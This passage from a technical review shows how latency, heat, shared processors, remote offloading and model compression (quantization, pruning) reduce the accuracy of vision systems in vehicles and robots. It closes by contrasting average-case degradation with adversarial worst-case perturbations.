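Suppose a car is 40 pixels wide in the image and moves sideways by 10 pixels per frame. A detector draws a box that fits it perfectly, but finishes one frame late. By then, the box and the car share 30 pixels of width and together cover 50, so the IoU is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.60. After three frames they share 10 pixels and cover 70, and the IoU is 0.14. For a box of width w and an object that has moved sideways by d pixels,

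IoU = (w − d) ÷ (w + d)

until d reaches w and the overlap ends. The table applies this to three widths, with the same movement of 10 pixels per frame.

| Frames late | Delay at 30 frames per second | 20 pixels wide | 40 pixels wide | 200 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 milliseconds | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 67 milliseconds | 0 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 100 milliseconds | 0 | 0.14 | 0.74 |

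At the usual threshold of 0.5, the 40-pixel box still counts as correct after one frame but not after two. It then counts as two errors, a false alarm at the old position and a missed car at the new one, so precision and recall both fall. Small boxes tolerate the least movement, although objects that look small because they are distant also tend to cross the picture more slowly.

### Streaming accuracy

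Ordinary tests do not measure this kind of error, because they compare each output with the frame that produced it, however long the detector took. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) proposed a measure called streaming accuracy. The evaluator scores the newest finished output against the current state of the world at every moment, which in practice means each time the camera captures a frame. If the detector has finished nothing new since the previous frame, its last output counts again. The evaluator can calculate average precision (AP) or any other ordinary score from these pairs of outputs and true positions.

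Even a very fast detector takes some time to run, so the evaluator always scores it on a frame that the detector has not finished processing. A high streaming score therefore requires either very short delays or predicting where objects will be.

Li and colleagues labelled the objects in every frame of street videos filmed from cars at 30 frames per second. They ran detectors of the time on a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card and calculated AP on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over several IoU thresholds.

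| Detector | Time per frame | How scored | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Task Cascade, full resolution | 700 milliseconds | Ordinary test | 38.0 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade, full resolution | 700 milliseconds | Streaming | 6.2 |
| RetinaNet, one-fifth of the width and height | 31 milliseconds | Streaming | 6.0 |
| Mask R-CNN, half the width and height | 57 milliseconds | Streaming | 12.0 |
| The same, waiting for fresh frames | 57 milliseconds | Streaming | 13.0 |
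| The same, also predicting movement | 57 milliseconds | Streaming | 16.7 |
| Mask R-CNN, three-quarters of the width and height, with both | 93 milliseconds | Streaming | 17.8 |

The most accurate detector, Hybrid Task Cascade, took 0.7 seconds to process one frame, during which the camera captured 21. Each output was therefore 0.7 seconds old when it appeared and 1.4 seconds old when the next one replaced it. RetinaNet could keep up with the camera, but only at a resolution so low that its AP for small objects was zero. The best choice was a detector between these extremes, which was still slower than the camera. Engineers often require a detector to finish each frame before the next one arrives, but in this test that requirement would have excluded the best choice.

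A detector can sometimes produce more current output by waiting for the next frame than by starting at once on the newest one available. Mask R-CNN needed about 1.7 frame intervals per image. If it starts on frame 0 at time 0, it finishes at time 1.7, when the newest frame is frame 1. Starting on frame 1 immediately would produce a result at time 3.4, while waiting for frame 2 would produce one at time 3.7. When frame 4 arrives, the newest output comes from frame 1 without waiting and from frame 2 with it. From frame 2 to frame 16, the output is on average 3 frames old without waiting and about 2.5 frames old with it. Li and colleagues have the detector wait if starting at once would make it finish earlier within a frame interval than it did last time. Here it would finish 0.4 of the way through an interval, compared with 0.7 last time, so it waits.

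Predicting movement helped more. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from irregular measurements, calculates each object's speed from earlier detections and moves its box forward to the present. This takes less than two milliseconds. Because prediction makes delay less harmful, the best detector with prediction was slower and more accurate than the best one without it.

In a simulation with unlimited graphics processors, the score rose only to 20.3. Extra processors let the detector start on every frame but do not shorten the time it needs for each one.

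### Newer measurements of the gap

These detectors are now old, but researchers still measure large losses on the small computers that vehicles and robots carry. In *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested detectors that use six cameras to locate objects in three dimensions. They compared their own system, LASP, with StreamPETR, an existing detector that they retrained for each processor's speed.

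| Processor | StreamPETR, frames per second | StreamPETR, streaming mAP | LASP, streaming mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (desktop graphics card) | 26.1 | 39.1% | 40.3% |
| GTX 1060 (older graphics card) | 6.4 | 36.8% | 39.8% |
| Jetson AGX Orin (computer for robots and vehicles) | 2.1 | 29.9% | 35.3% |

StreamPETR lost 9.2 points between the fastest and slowest processor. LASP lost 5.0, because it predicts a path for each object and moves the box along that path according to how long the computation took. On the Jetson, repeating the last result gave 30.4%. Moving each box at a constant speed, which takes little computation, gave 33.1%, about the same as the 33.4% from a software optimisation that raised the processing rate to 3.4 frames per second.

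Irregular delays also cause problems for detectors that combine several frames. These detectors learn from frames at fixed intervals, but a busy processor skips frames unpredictably, so the detector may misjudge how far objects have moved. When Peng and colleagues removed the part of LASP that corrects for this, its score on the Jetson fell from 35.3% to 32.7%.

The gap is also large for models that outline a single object in video. In *StreamDAM* (2026), an accurate model lost nearly 19 points when it had to keep up with video at 30 frames per second and each outline stayed in use until the next was ready. A redesigned version recovered about 97% of that loss. *Bend the Clock* (2026) uses event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole frames, and predicts where objects will be when the result becomes available.

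Very large images delay results even on strong hardware. *Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale* (2026) describes drone images so large that software has to cut them into tiles, search each tile and join the results, which takes seconds per frame. It proposes a streaming version of the tracking score HOTA. HOTA is the geometric mean of a tracker's scores for finding objects and for keeping their identities apart, averaged over several overlap thresholds. At one threshold, a tracker with 64 for finding objects and 36 for identities would score √(64 × 36) = 48.

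### Delay and stopping distance

For a vehicle, delay also means distance. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, give the stopping distance as

d = v² ÷ (2a) + v × L

where v is the speed, a the strongest possible braking and L the delay between sensing an obstacle and applying the brakes. The first term is the distance covered while braking, and the second is the distance covered before braking begins. At 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), with braking of 6 metres per second squared, the first term is 225 ÷ 12 = 18.75 metres.

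| Delay | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1.5 metres | 20.25 metres |
| 0.2 seconds | 3 metres | 21.75 metres |
| 3 seconds | 45 metres | 63.75 metres |

Increasing the delay from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds adds only 1.5 metres. A delay of 3 seconds, which can occur on mobile networks, more than triples the distance. The formula assumes that the model detects the obstacle in the first frame that shows it. If the model processes ten frames per second and misses the obstacle in the first two, the car travels another 3 metres.

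### A simulated car with delayed commands

Weng and Yun also measured how delay affects a whole drive in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their network takes a single camera image and the car's speed, and directly produces steering, throttle and brake commands. To add a delay, the simulator kept applying the previous command for a set time after the network computed a new one. Each setting had only 12 runs, covering two routes in each of two towns at three levels of traffic.

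At delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed 92–100% of its routes, depending on the network version and image resolution, and collided in 0–25% of runs. At 200 milliseconds, it completed 0–8% of its routes, or at most one in 12, and collided in 83–100% of runs. At 150 milliseconds, one full-resolution version still completed 11 of 12 routes but collided in seven. It crossed lane markings an average of 66.5 times per route, up from 9.8 at 100 milliseconds.

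Delayed steering is a more plausible cause of the sudden jump in lane crossings than longer stopping distance. A delayed network corrects for a position that the car has already left, so the car keeps turning after it is back in the middle of the lane and drifts to the other side. With enough delay, each correction can overshoot more than the one before. Stopping distance cannot explain such a sudden change, since an extra tenth of a second adds only 1.5 metres at 15 metres per second.

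The experiment does not isolate the effect of delay. For delays of 100 milliseconds or more, Weng and Yun lengthened the interval between commands to match the delay. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the car received five commands per second, compared with 20 in the tests with the shortest delays. A car that changes its steering so rarely might leave its lane even if every command took effect immediately. Running the simulation with a 200-millisecond delay and a new command every 50 milliseconds would separate the two effects.

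The combination is realistic for a single slow processor, which delivers results both late and infrequently. A slow network connection, however, can delay every result without making results less frequent, so the sharp decline around 150 milliseconds may not apply to a car that relies on a remote server.

#### Switching resolution near traffic lights

Lower resolution makes a network faster but removes the detail it needs to recognise small objects. Weng and Yun found that reducing the image's width and height to three-quarters led to many more red-light violations but hardly changed how often the car left its lane. They therefore trained one network to work at both resolutions. It normally used the smaller image, switched to the full one within 5 metres of a traffic light, and switched back when the car was more than 15 metres away.

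| Resolution | Delay | Routes completed | Runs with a collision | Red lights run, all 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always three-quarters | 50 milliseconds | 12 of 12 | 2 | 42 |
| Switching | 50 or 100 milliseconds | 12 of 12 | 0 | 15 |
| Always full | 100 milliseconds | 11 of 12 | 1 | 14 |
| Always three-quarters | 100 milliseconds | 12 of 12 | 3 | 43 |
| Switching | 100 or 150 milliseconds | 12 of 12 | 0 | 17 |
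| Always full | 150 milliseconds | 11 of 12 | 7 | 18 |

Switching reduced red-light violations almost as much as always using full resolution, without the added collisions. Collision counts differ little except in the last row, but the drop from 42 or 43 violations to 15 or 17 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The software got the traffic lights' positions from the simulator. A real car could get them from a map, but it would have to switch earlier. At 15 metres per second it needs almost 19 metres to stop even without delay, so recognising a red light from 5 metres away would be too late. The method also works only for small objects whose locations are known in advance, so it can't be used to detect a child running into the road.

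### Heat

A system that is fast enough in a short test may slow down later. Processors turn the power they use into heat, and a chip that reaches its temperature limit lowers its clock speed to prevent damage. This thermal throttling slows every program on the chip.

Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing at the Edge*, ran a vision-language model with two billion parameters continuously in three 30-minute sessions on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. The room was at about 20 °C and the computer had a fan. In each session, the main processor began to slow itself to limit heat after 14–17 minutes. The model produced text about 24% more slowly in the last five minutes than in the first five. With an added accelerator, a chip designed to run such models, the temperature stayed around 54 °C and the speed did not change.

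Two studies of language models found similar slowdowns, although neither tested perception systems. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), sustained work slowed a Galaxy S24 Ultra by 15% and an iPhone by 41.5%. *ThermE* (2026) reports that a Jetson AGX Orin at 48 °C began to throttle only after it had used most of its room for further heating. Software that waits for the chip's own protection to act therefore has little time to switch to a lighter model.

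Outdoor equipment can get much hotter than a test room. Roy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat*, simulated a robot's computer in a sealed box in the sun. Their model updates the chip's temperature T at every step:

new T = T + (Δt ÷ τ) × (air temperature + R × P − T)

Here Δt is the length of the step, P the power in watts, R the temperature rise per watt and τ the time the chip needs to cover about 63% of the way to its final temperature. With R set to 2 °C per watt and τ to 30 seconds, a large detector that uses 25 watts eventually heats the chip to 50 °C above the air temperature. The chip starts to throttle at 90 °C and stops throttling when it cools to 85 °C. When the air is at 35 °C, the chip settles at 85 °C and never starts to throttle. When the air is at 45 °C, the chip would settle at 95 °C without throttling.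 If it starts at air temperature, it reaches 90 °C after 30 × ln(10), or about 69 seconds. When the air is at 55 °C, this takes about 36 seconds.

In two-minute simulated missions, a robot that always used the large detector went up to 12.5 seconds without an on-time result at 45 °C, and up to 91 seconds at 55 °C. The deadline was so tight that the detector missed it about half the time even on a cool chip. Software that chose a model by forecasting the temperature never caused throttling, but a well-tuned rule based on the current temperature did about as well.

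When the deadline was 25% longer, throttling did little harm as long as the software could switch models. A simple method that switched to a lighter detector after each slow result missed at most 1% of deadlines. It also gave more accurate on-time results than the forecasting method, which used the large detector too rarely.

It is uncertain whether real robots would lose detections for so long. Roy and colleagues chose the thermal values themselves, and the laptop chip they used to check the heating model never throttled. In a 2026 test they cite, a Jetson AGX Orin in an outdoor enclosure at 40 °C throttled under an artificial stress program but not when running an ordinary detector, which used about half as much power.

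A heavy workload can slow a system before heat does. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a traffic-sign system for a Jetson Orin Nano that first finds signs and then identifies each one. Identifying a sign takes about 20 milliseconds, so a street with five signs adds about 100 milliseconds. When the system processed every frame, it ran at only 13.25 frames per second, even though the chip had not reached its temperature limit. The system therefore searches only some frames for signs and tracks those signs through the frames in between. It averaged 16.18 frames per second on a 55-minute drive. This design is slowest on streets with many signs, where a driver may need its help most.

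### Shared processors and worst-case delays

Other programs on the same computer can slow a model as much as heat does. When Liao and colleagues kept all four cores of the Raspberry Pi busy with other calculations, the vision-language model ran 45% more slowly on the main processor but only 12% more slowly on the accelerator.

Average speed is a poor measure of such delays. A car that processes 99 frames in 50 milliseconds each and one frame in two seconds has an average of about 70 milliseconds, but at 15 metres per second it travels 30 metres while it waits for the slow frame. In *FALCON*, Que, Liu and Yao (2026) measured the slowest frame time as a multiple of the median on several processors. On one powerful graphics card, the ratio was 1.07 when the card was otherwise idle and 2.13 when another program was using it. The ratio ranged from 1.1 to 4.4 on a Jetson Orin NX and reached 23.6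 in the worst run, on a graphics processor in a shared data centre. Longer tests had slower frames, so the slowest frame time in a short test is not a safe upper limit.

#### FALCON: marking old results as old

The FALCON system uses six cameras to map the space around a car. It runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. Que and colleagues chose a network that performs the same amount of calculation for every scene, which makes its running time more predictable. They can use the number of clock cycles to calculate an upper limit on the computing time for two of the steps.

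Other delays remain, so a watchdog, a small program with a timer, checks whether each result is ready within 100 milliseconds. If a result is late, the watchdog sends the previous one, shifted to account for the car's own movement and marked as out of date. The mark lets the application slow the car or leave more distance instead of treating the old result as current.

The test covered three runs of 100,000 frames each. The system produced an output for every frame within 110.2 milliseconds, slightly over the deadline because the watchdog sometimes started late. In the run that Que and colleagues describe in most detail, 88 frames (0.088%) missed the deadline. The watchdog replaced 68 of them with old results, and the other 20 finished soon enough after the deadline to go out as new results.

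These runs used a simpler stand-in for the mapping network. The full system needs about 1.3 seconds per frame, 13 times the deadline, so the watchdog would have to send old results most of the time. The test shows that the delivery method works when late frames are rare, but FALCON is not yet usable for driving.

Old results also cause errors that the mark cannot prevent. For example, a pedestrian who first comes into view during a late frame does not appear in the previous result. Que and colleagues found that the system correctly labelled 14.8% of pedestrian-occupied space with fresh results, 11.6% with results from half a second earlier, and 8.1% with results from one second earlier. If 0.088% of frames are late and each reuses a result from half a second earlier, the average loss is 0.00088 × (14.8 − 11.6), or about 0.003 percentage points. This average assumes that late frames occur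 independently of what is happening on the road. Even the fresh results are far too poor for automatic braking.

### Fast local models with slower remote help

A remote server can run a large model faster than a car can, but the connection adds a delay that varies widely. *Denial of Deadline* (Tavori, Sela and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from 2023 in which a large detector took 859 milliseconds on a Jetson Orin and 147 milliseconds on a data-centre processor. The median round trip over a 5G mobile network was 68 milliseconds, so a typical remote answer would take about 215 milliseconds, a quarter of the local time. But for the slowest 1% of messages, the round trip took at least 3 seconds. Weak signals, crowded links and TCP resending lost packets can all cause such delays.

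Many systems combine a small local model with a stronger remote one. The local model processes every frame by its deadline, while the system sends selected frames to the remote model. If the remote result arrives in time, the system uses it to improve the local result. If it arrives late, the system discards it or, in some designs, moves its bounding boxes to the objects' estimated current positions and uses them for later frames. Developers can also shrink the large model until it runs locally, which usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

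The local model keeps the system working when the connection is slow, but makes the loss of accuracy hard to notice. Tavori and colleagues measured this loss for a system that tracks objects in street videos filmed from cars. A small detector, YOLOX-Nano, ran locally on every frame. A larger one, YOLOX-X, ran remotely on one frame in every five to ten, with a deadline of 250 milliseconds. The system carried the remote detections forward to the frames in between by estimating how the objects and the camera had moved.

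The researchers simulated a remote service that other users had overloaded with bursts of valid requests. In normal operation, 99% of remote answers arrived within about 92 milliseconds. During the overload, that time rose to more than 2 seconds, and even the average answer missed the deadline. When they ran the tracker on real videos with these simulated delays, tracking quality, measured by HOTA, fell by 7.0 points on average, which left the system hardly better than the small detector alone. The system still returned a result for every frame, so an operator who checked only whether the service was responding would have seen nothing wrong.

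The number of late answers is a poor measure of the harm. With identical delays, the loss ranged from 2.0 to 18.7 points depending on which part of the videos coincided with the overload. The remote model contributes little on an empty road but a great deal when the small detector performs poorly. Tracking quality fell by nearly half for trucks and substantially for bicycles, motorcycles and stop signs.

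The drop in tracking quality depends only on when the answers arrive, so a sudden rise in ordinary traffic that caused the same delays would do as much harm as the overload attack Tavori and colleagues describe.

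## Smaller and lower-precision models

A model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, more than many phones and small computers can hold. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up 3.5 gigabytes. Moving fewer bits between memory and processor also saves power. Developers therefore often shrink a model before they install it on a camera or vehicle. The smaller model can be as accurate as the original on clean images but less accurate on degraded ones.

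### Ways to shrink a model

Weight quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 32 or 16. The rounded weights affect every image the model processes, whereas coefficient quantization in a codec rounds one image at a time. Many methods also round the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network calculates for each image.

Pruning removes a network's least important connections, typically those with weights closest to zero, and developers usually retrain the rest. They can also choose a smaller network from the start.

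A model that uses less memory does not always run faster. Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026) tested robot-control models in *LoopQ* and found that 4-bit weights reduced memory use by a factor of two to three. On a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer made for robots, the 4-bit versions were 13–93% slower than the 16-bit originals. Converting compact weights back into numbers that the processor can multiply takes time, so the model runs faster only if reading the weights from memory was the main delay.

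### Rounding near a decision boundary

Suppose a model distinguishes stop signs from round no-entry signs with two measurements, the strength of the corners and the roundness of the outline:

score = 0.74 × corners − 0.46 × roundness

A positive score means a stop sign. Four bits can represent 16 values, for example −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, so the weights become 0.7 and −0.5. Blur softens the corners and makes the sign look rounder.

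| Image of a stop sign | Corners | Roundness | Score, original weights | Score, rounded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 1 | 3.24 | 3.00 |
| Blurred | 2 | 3 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

Rounding lowers both scores by a similar amount, but only the blurred sign's score was close enough to zero for the answer to change. Bukhari and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their own results. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) provides some support from vision-language models, where quantization shifted the scores of possible answers without changing many of the answers. The shift was larger with 4-bit weights than with 8-bit weights.

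### Recti-Q: a loss that clean images hide

In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) compared image classifiers before and after converting their weights to 4 bits. The table shows the accuracy of one classifier, DeiT-small, on clean ImageNet photographs and on four ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity.

| Weights | Clean | Contrast change | Gaussian noise | Shot noise | Impulse noise |
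|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 79.85% | 39.46% | 33.18% | 30.36% | 32.82% |
| 4-bit | 78.94% | 33.84% | 28.88% | 26.30% | 28.92% |
| Loss in points | 0.91 | 5.62 | 4.30 | 4.06 | 3.90 |

The researchers selected these corruptions because they caused the largest losses, so the average over all 15 types is probably smaller.

With 3-bit weights, DeiT-small still classified 73.6% of clean images correctly, but its average accuracy over the four corruptions fell to 12.1%, compared with 34.0% for the original model. With 2-bit weights, it classified only 4.6% of clean images correctly.

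ResNet-50 lost only 0.07 points on clean images and 0.15 under impulse noise, but nearly all of its weights probably kept their full precision. Its stored size fell only from 97.8 to 91.0 megabytes, about the reduction expected from quantizing its final layer alone, while DeiT-small shrank from 84.2 to 26.2. ResNet-50's small losses therefore do not show that it tolerates 4-bit weights.

#### The corrective adapter

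Recti-Q is also the name of a small add-on that the researchers designed to repair the damage. It leaves the quantized network as it is and corrects the scores that the final layer gives to the classes:

corrected scores = W × u + (α ÷ r) × B × A × u

Here u is the list of features that enters the final layer, W holds that layer's quantized weights, and A and B are two small tables of new weights that make up the adapter. For DeiT-small, A condenses 384 features into r = 64 numbers, and B turns these into 1,000 corrections, one per class. The constant α scales these corrections. The adapter has 64 × (384 + 1,000) = 88,576 weights and adds about a third of a megabyte. B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues trained it only on clean images, using 5% of ImageNet's training set.

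The adapter recovered 2.68 of the 5.62 points lost under contrast change, but only 0.42 of the 4.30 lost under Gaussian noise and 0.27 of the 3.90 lost under impulse noise. The adapter can only reweight the features that reach the final layer, so it cannot restore information the quantized network has lost.

With the adapter, the quantized ResNet-50's accuracy under impulse noise rose from 19.7% to 27.0%, well above the full-precision model's 19.8%. Quantization had lowered that accuracy by only 0.15 points, so most of the gain must come from the extra training. Adding the same adapter to the full-precision models would show how much of DeiT-small's improvement comes from reversing the loss caused by quantization.

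### Robots, detectors and pruned networks

Bukhari and colleagues also found hidden losses in some robot-control models, using more than 180,000 simulated task attempts. They compared each quantized model with its original on standard tasks and on versions altered by changes such as sensor noise, different lighting, another camera angle or a reworded instruction. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, for two models with 4-bit weights.

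| Model | Quantization method | Standard tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | Plain rounding | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | QuantVLA, which also rounds activations | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| UniVLA | Plain rounding | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| UniVLA | AWQ, which adjusts the rounding with sample data | −0.7 | −4.3 |

QuantVLA performed worse relative to the original model as the alterations got stronger. At the mildest level, the quantized model did slightly better (88.8% against 87.0%), but at the strongest it did much worse (43.8% against 56.2%). Of the types of alteration, changed camera angles caused the largest drop relative to the original, so poor image quality explains only part of the result.

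Lower precision does not always cause hidden losses. Bukhari and colleagues found that plain rounding to 8 bits was safe on all four models they tested, and to 4 bits on three of them.

*Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (Karimov, Imani and Kazakov, 2025) compared five sizes of the YOLO12 object detector. The table gives average precision for the smallest and largest models. Its scores under medium Gaussian noise are calculated from the percentage drops the paper reports.

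| Detector | Clean, 32-bit | Clean, 8-bit | Noisy, 32-bit | Noisy, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 40.5 | 33.3 | 16.5 | 13.1 |
| Largest | 55.1 | 52.0 | 40.1 | 34.0 |

Quantization lowered the largest detector's score by about three points on clean images and six on noisy ones. The smallest detector lost seven points even on clean images, so an ordinary test would have revealed the problem. Under blur, the 8-bit versions mostly lost about the same share of their score as the originals.

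These 8-bit versions also round activations, and the software sets the rounding range by running sample images through the model. When Karimov and colleagues replaced half of the samples with degraded images, the largest detector's score under noise rose to 36.2, but its score on clean images fell to 50.3, and the other sizes showed no consistent benefit. Sixteen-bit versions had almost the same accuracy as the 32-bit originals and, on the graphics card in this test, ran slightly faster than the 8-bit versions.

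Pruning can also reduce accuracy in ways that tests on clean images miss. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) repeatedly removed weights and retrained the network, then measured how much they could remove before accuracy fell by more than half a percentage point. For a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, the limit was 85.8% of the weights on clean images but averaged 63.6% on corrupted ones. For a smaller network, tested on small photographs with several types of noise, almost no weights could be removed. Retraining that network with corrupted images restored much of the share that could be removed.

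However, *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* (2024) reports that networks pruned by removing single weights or whole filters handled corrupted inputs at least as well as the originals.

### When compression seems to help

Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable results, in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*. They applied 15 combinations of pruning, quantization and weight clustering to three networks. Clustering makes many weights share one value, so the file stores 16 values and a short reference for each weight. They tested the networks on small photographs with the same 15 types of corruption as ImageNet-C. The score is the mean corruption error (mCE), measured relative to each network's uncompressed version instead of AlexNet, so the uncompressed version scores 100.

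On each of two image sets, 31 of the 45 compressed networks (69%) scored 100 or less, meaning they made no more errors on corrupted images than the original networks did. The best, a ResNet-50 that combined all three techniques, scored 76.7 and was eight times smaller. The worst, another ResNet-50, scored 201.7 after being trained with simulated rounding and then converted to 8 bits.

Extra training probably explains much of the improvement. The best network's accuracy on clean images rose from 88% to 92.7%, a 39% drop in errors, while its errors on corrupted images fell by 23%. Compression alone should not produce such a gain on clean images. Conversion to 8 bits without further training raised the average score to 105.5 on one image set and 109.0 on the other. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the uncompressed networks the same extra training.

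Rounding itself may still make models more accurate on corrupted images. Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, 2025) studied CLIP and similar models with 8-bit weights and activations. On artificially corrupted images, the quantized versions were on average 8.9% more accurate than the originals, in relative terms. On natural variations, such as drawings instead of photographs, they were slightly less accurate. The researchers found that rounding errors mostly mask the weaker components of a model's features, which carry fine detail. A model that relies less on fine detail should be less sensitive to noise but worse at telling similar objects apart.

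This result does not contradict Recti-Q, because Bouguerra and colleagues used 8 bits instead of 4, retrained many of the models, and counted only versions that had lost less than 2% of their clean accuracy.

### A smaller network or fewer bits

Developers with a fixed amount of memory can choose between a small network at high precision and a larger one at low precision. In Karimov and colleagues' test, network size mattered more than precision. The smallest 32-bit detector scored about 15 points lower than the largest on clean images and 24 points lower on images with medium noise.

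In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) compared the two options using vision-language models from one family, Qwen2-VL. The test used 100 photographs of food, each in a clean version and 18 degraded ones.

| Model | Average accuracy | Accuracy in very low light | How well confidence separates right from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, 16-bit | 90.4% | 60% | 0.95 |
| 2 billion parameters, 4-bit | 88.8% | 59% | 0.80 |
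| 7 billion parameters, 4-bit | 93.5% | 80% | 0.98 |

The last column is the chance that the model is more confident in a random correct answer than in a random wrong one, so random confidence scores would give 0.5. Quantizing the small model hardly changed its accuracy but made its confidence much less useful. The larger 4-bit model was best in all three respects, at least for this model family and task.

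*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* compared Qwen2.5-VL, which has seven billion parameters and ran at 4 bits, with SmolVLM2, which has half a billion parameters, a different design and 16-bit weights. On 100 images on which both had answered correctly, moderate blur lowered the accuracy of each by three percentage points. This comparison cannot separate the effects of size, design and precision, so the study added two more versions of Qwen2.5-VL.

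| Model | Precision | Clean | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2, 0.5 billion | 16-bit | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 4-bit | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 16-bit | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 16-bit | 81% | 77% |

The study treats the middle two rows as a sign that quantization makes the model more sensitive to blur, but the choice of images could also produce this difference. The test included only images that the 4-bit model had answered correctly, so its score started at 100% and could only fall. On the blurred images, the two versions did equally well.

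The small model, SmolVLM2, also failed on questions containing a negation, a weakness that ordinary scores did not reveal. On clean images from COCO, it and the 4-bit Qwen2.5-VL described the scene about equally well by a lenient measure (92.2% and 91.0%). When asked whether it was true that a visible object was not in the picture, SmolVLM2 wrongly answered yes every time, and Qwen2.5-VL did so in 14% of cases.

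### Acceptance tests with clean images only

An operator who accepts any compressed model that loses less than one percentage point on clean images would accept the 4-bit DeiT-small, which loses 0.91 points there but 5.62 under strong contrast change. A stricter limit would not solve the problem, because QuantVLA lost only 0.2 points on standard tasks and could still pass. Tightening the limit would also reject models that handle degraded images well.

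A better test is to run the original and the shrunken model on the same images, both clean and degraded to several levels of severity. The operator should limit the acceptable loss of accuracy for each condition the camera is likely to encounter, because an average over mild and severe conditions can hide a large loss in one of them. If the conditions are unpredictable, Liebenwein and colleagues advise against pruning at all.

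The test also has to be large enough to detect the loss. Bukhari and colleagues calculate that 200 attempts can reliably detect only differences above 9.4 points, while 2,000 can detect differences of 1.6 points. A comparison on 100 blurred images could easily miss a loss as large as the one in Recti-Q.

Operators should test a model with the software that will run it in use, because the software can affect performance even when the weights are the same. Bukhari and colleagues ran the same 16-bit file with two different programs. Success rates on standard tasks were similar, at 96.5% and 97.0%, but on altered tasks the rate was 86.6% with the first program and 82.9% with the second.

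## Accidental degradation and deliberate manipulation compared

Operators can judge how well a model copes with noise, compression or packet loss by its average performance over the faults their equipment is likely to produce. That average is a poor guide to how the model will perform under attack, because an attacker can search for a change that makes it fail.

### Average loss and greatest loss

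Developers measure a model's errors with a loss, a number that is higher the worse the answer is. For accidental degradation, the relevant figure is the expected loss:

average-case loss = average over images x and degradations c of L(f(c(x)), y)

Here f is the model, y is the correct label and L is the loss. The degradation c is random, and each type occurs as often as it does in actual use. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) uses a similar formula to average accuracy over 19 types of corruption at five severities. Such a benchmark gives every type equal weight, although the operator of a camera in a tunnel could ignore fog.

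For deliberate manipulation, Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, describe the attacker's task as finding a maximum. Averaged over images, this gives

worst-case loss = average over images x of [the greatest L(f(x + δ), y) for any change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

where δ is the list of amounts added to the pixel values, ‖δ‖ its size and ε the largest size allowed. Some researchers define size as the largest change to any single value. Others use the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

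Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 noisy copies of a stop-sign image and the model misreads three of them. The average-case error for this image is 0.3%. If an attacker can choose among the same 1,000 copies, the worst-case error is 100%, because the attacker can pick one of the three that the model misreads.

Evaluators can estimate the average loss by trying random degradations, but they usually can't calculate the maximum loss for a large network, so they search for it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, then changes every value by a fixed amount, ε, in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps and usually finds worse errors. A model that withstands one search may still fail under a stronger one.

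### Why a chosen change can be so small

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a positive total means "stop sign", an image has 10,000 values, every weight is +1 or −1, and the total is 10,000. An attacker who knows the weights can lower each value with a weight of +1 by one and raise each value with a weight of −1 by one. Every change reduces the total by one, so it falls to zero. If pixel values range from 0 to 255, hardly anyone would see a change of one.

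Random noise of the same strength raises some values and lowers others, so most of the effects cancel out. The total typically changes by only 100, the square root of the number of values. To move the total by 10,000, noise would have to change each value by about 100, and half the time it would move the total in the harmless direction.

If each of n input values changes by e, deliberately chosen changes move the total by n × e, while random ones move it by about √n × e. The deliberate changes therefore have about √n times the effect. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, n is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528, so the ratio is about 388.

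Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, studied the difference between random and deliberate changes to the input for linear and quadratic classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, then proved a more general result. In a random direction, the distance from an image to a point where the model's answer changes is of the order of √d times the shortest such distance in any direction, where d is the number of input values.

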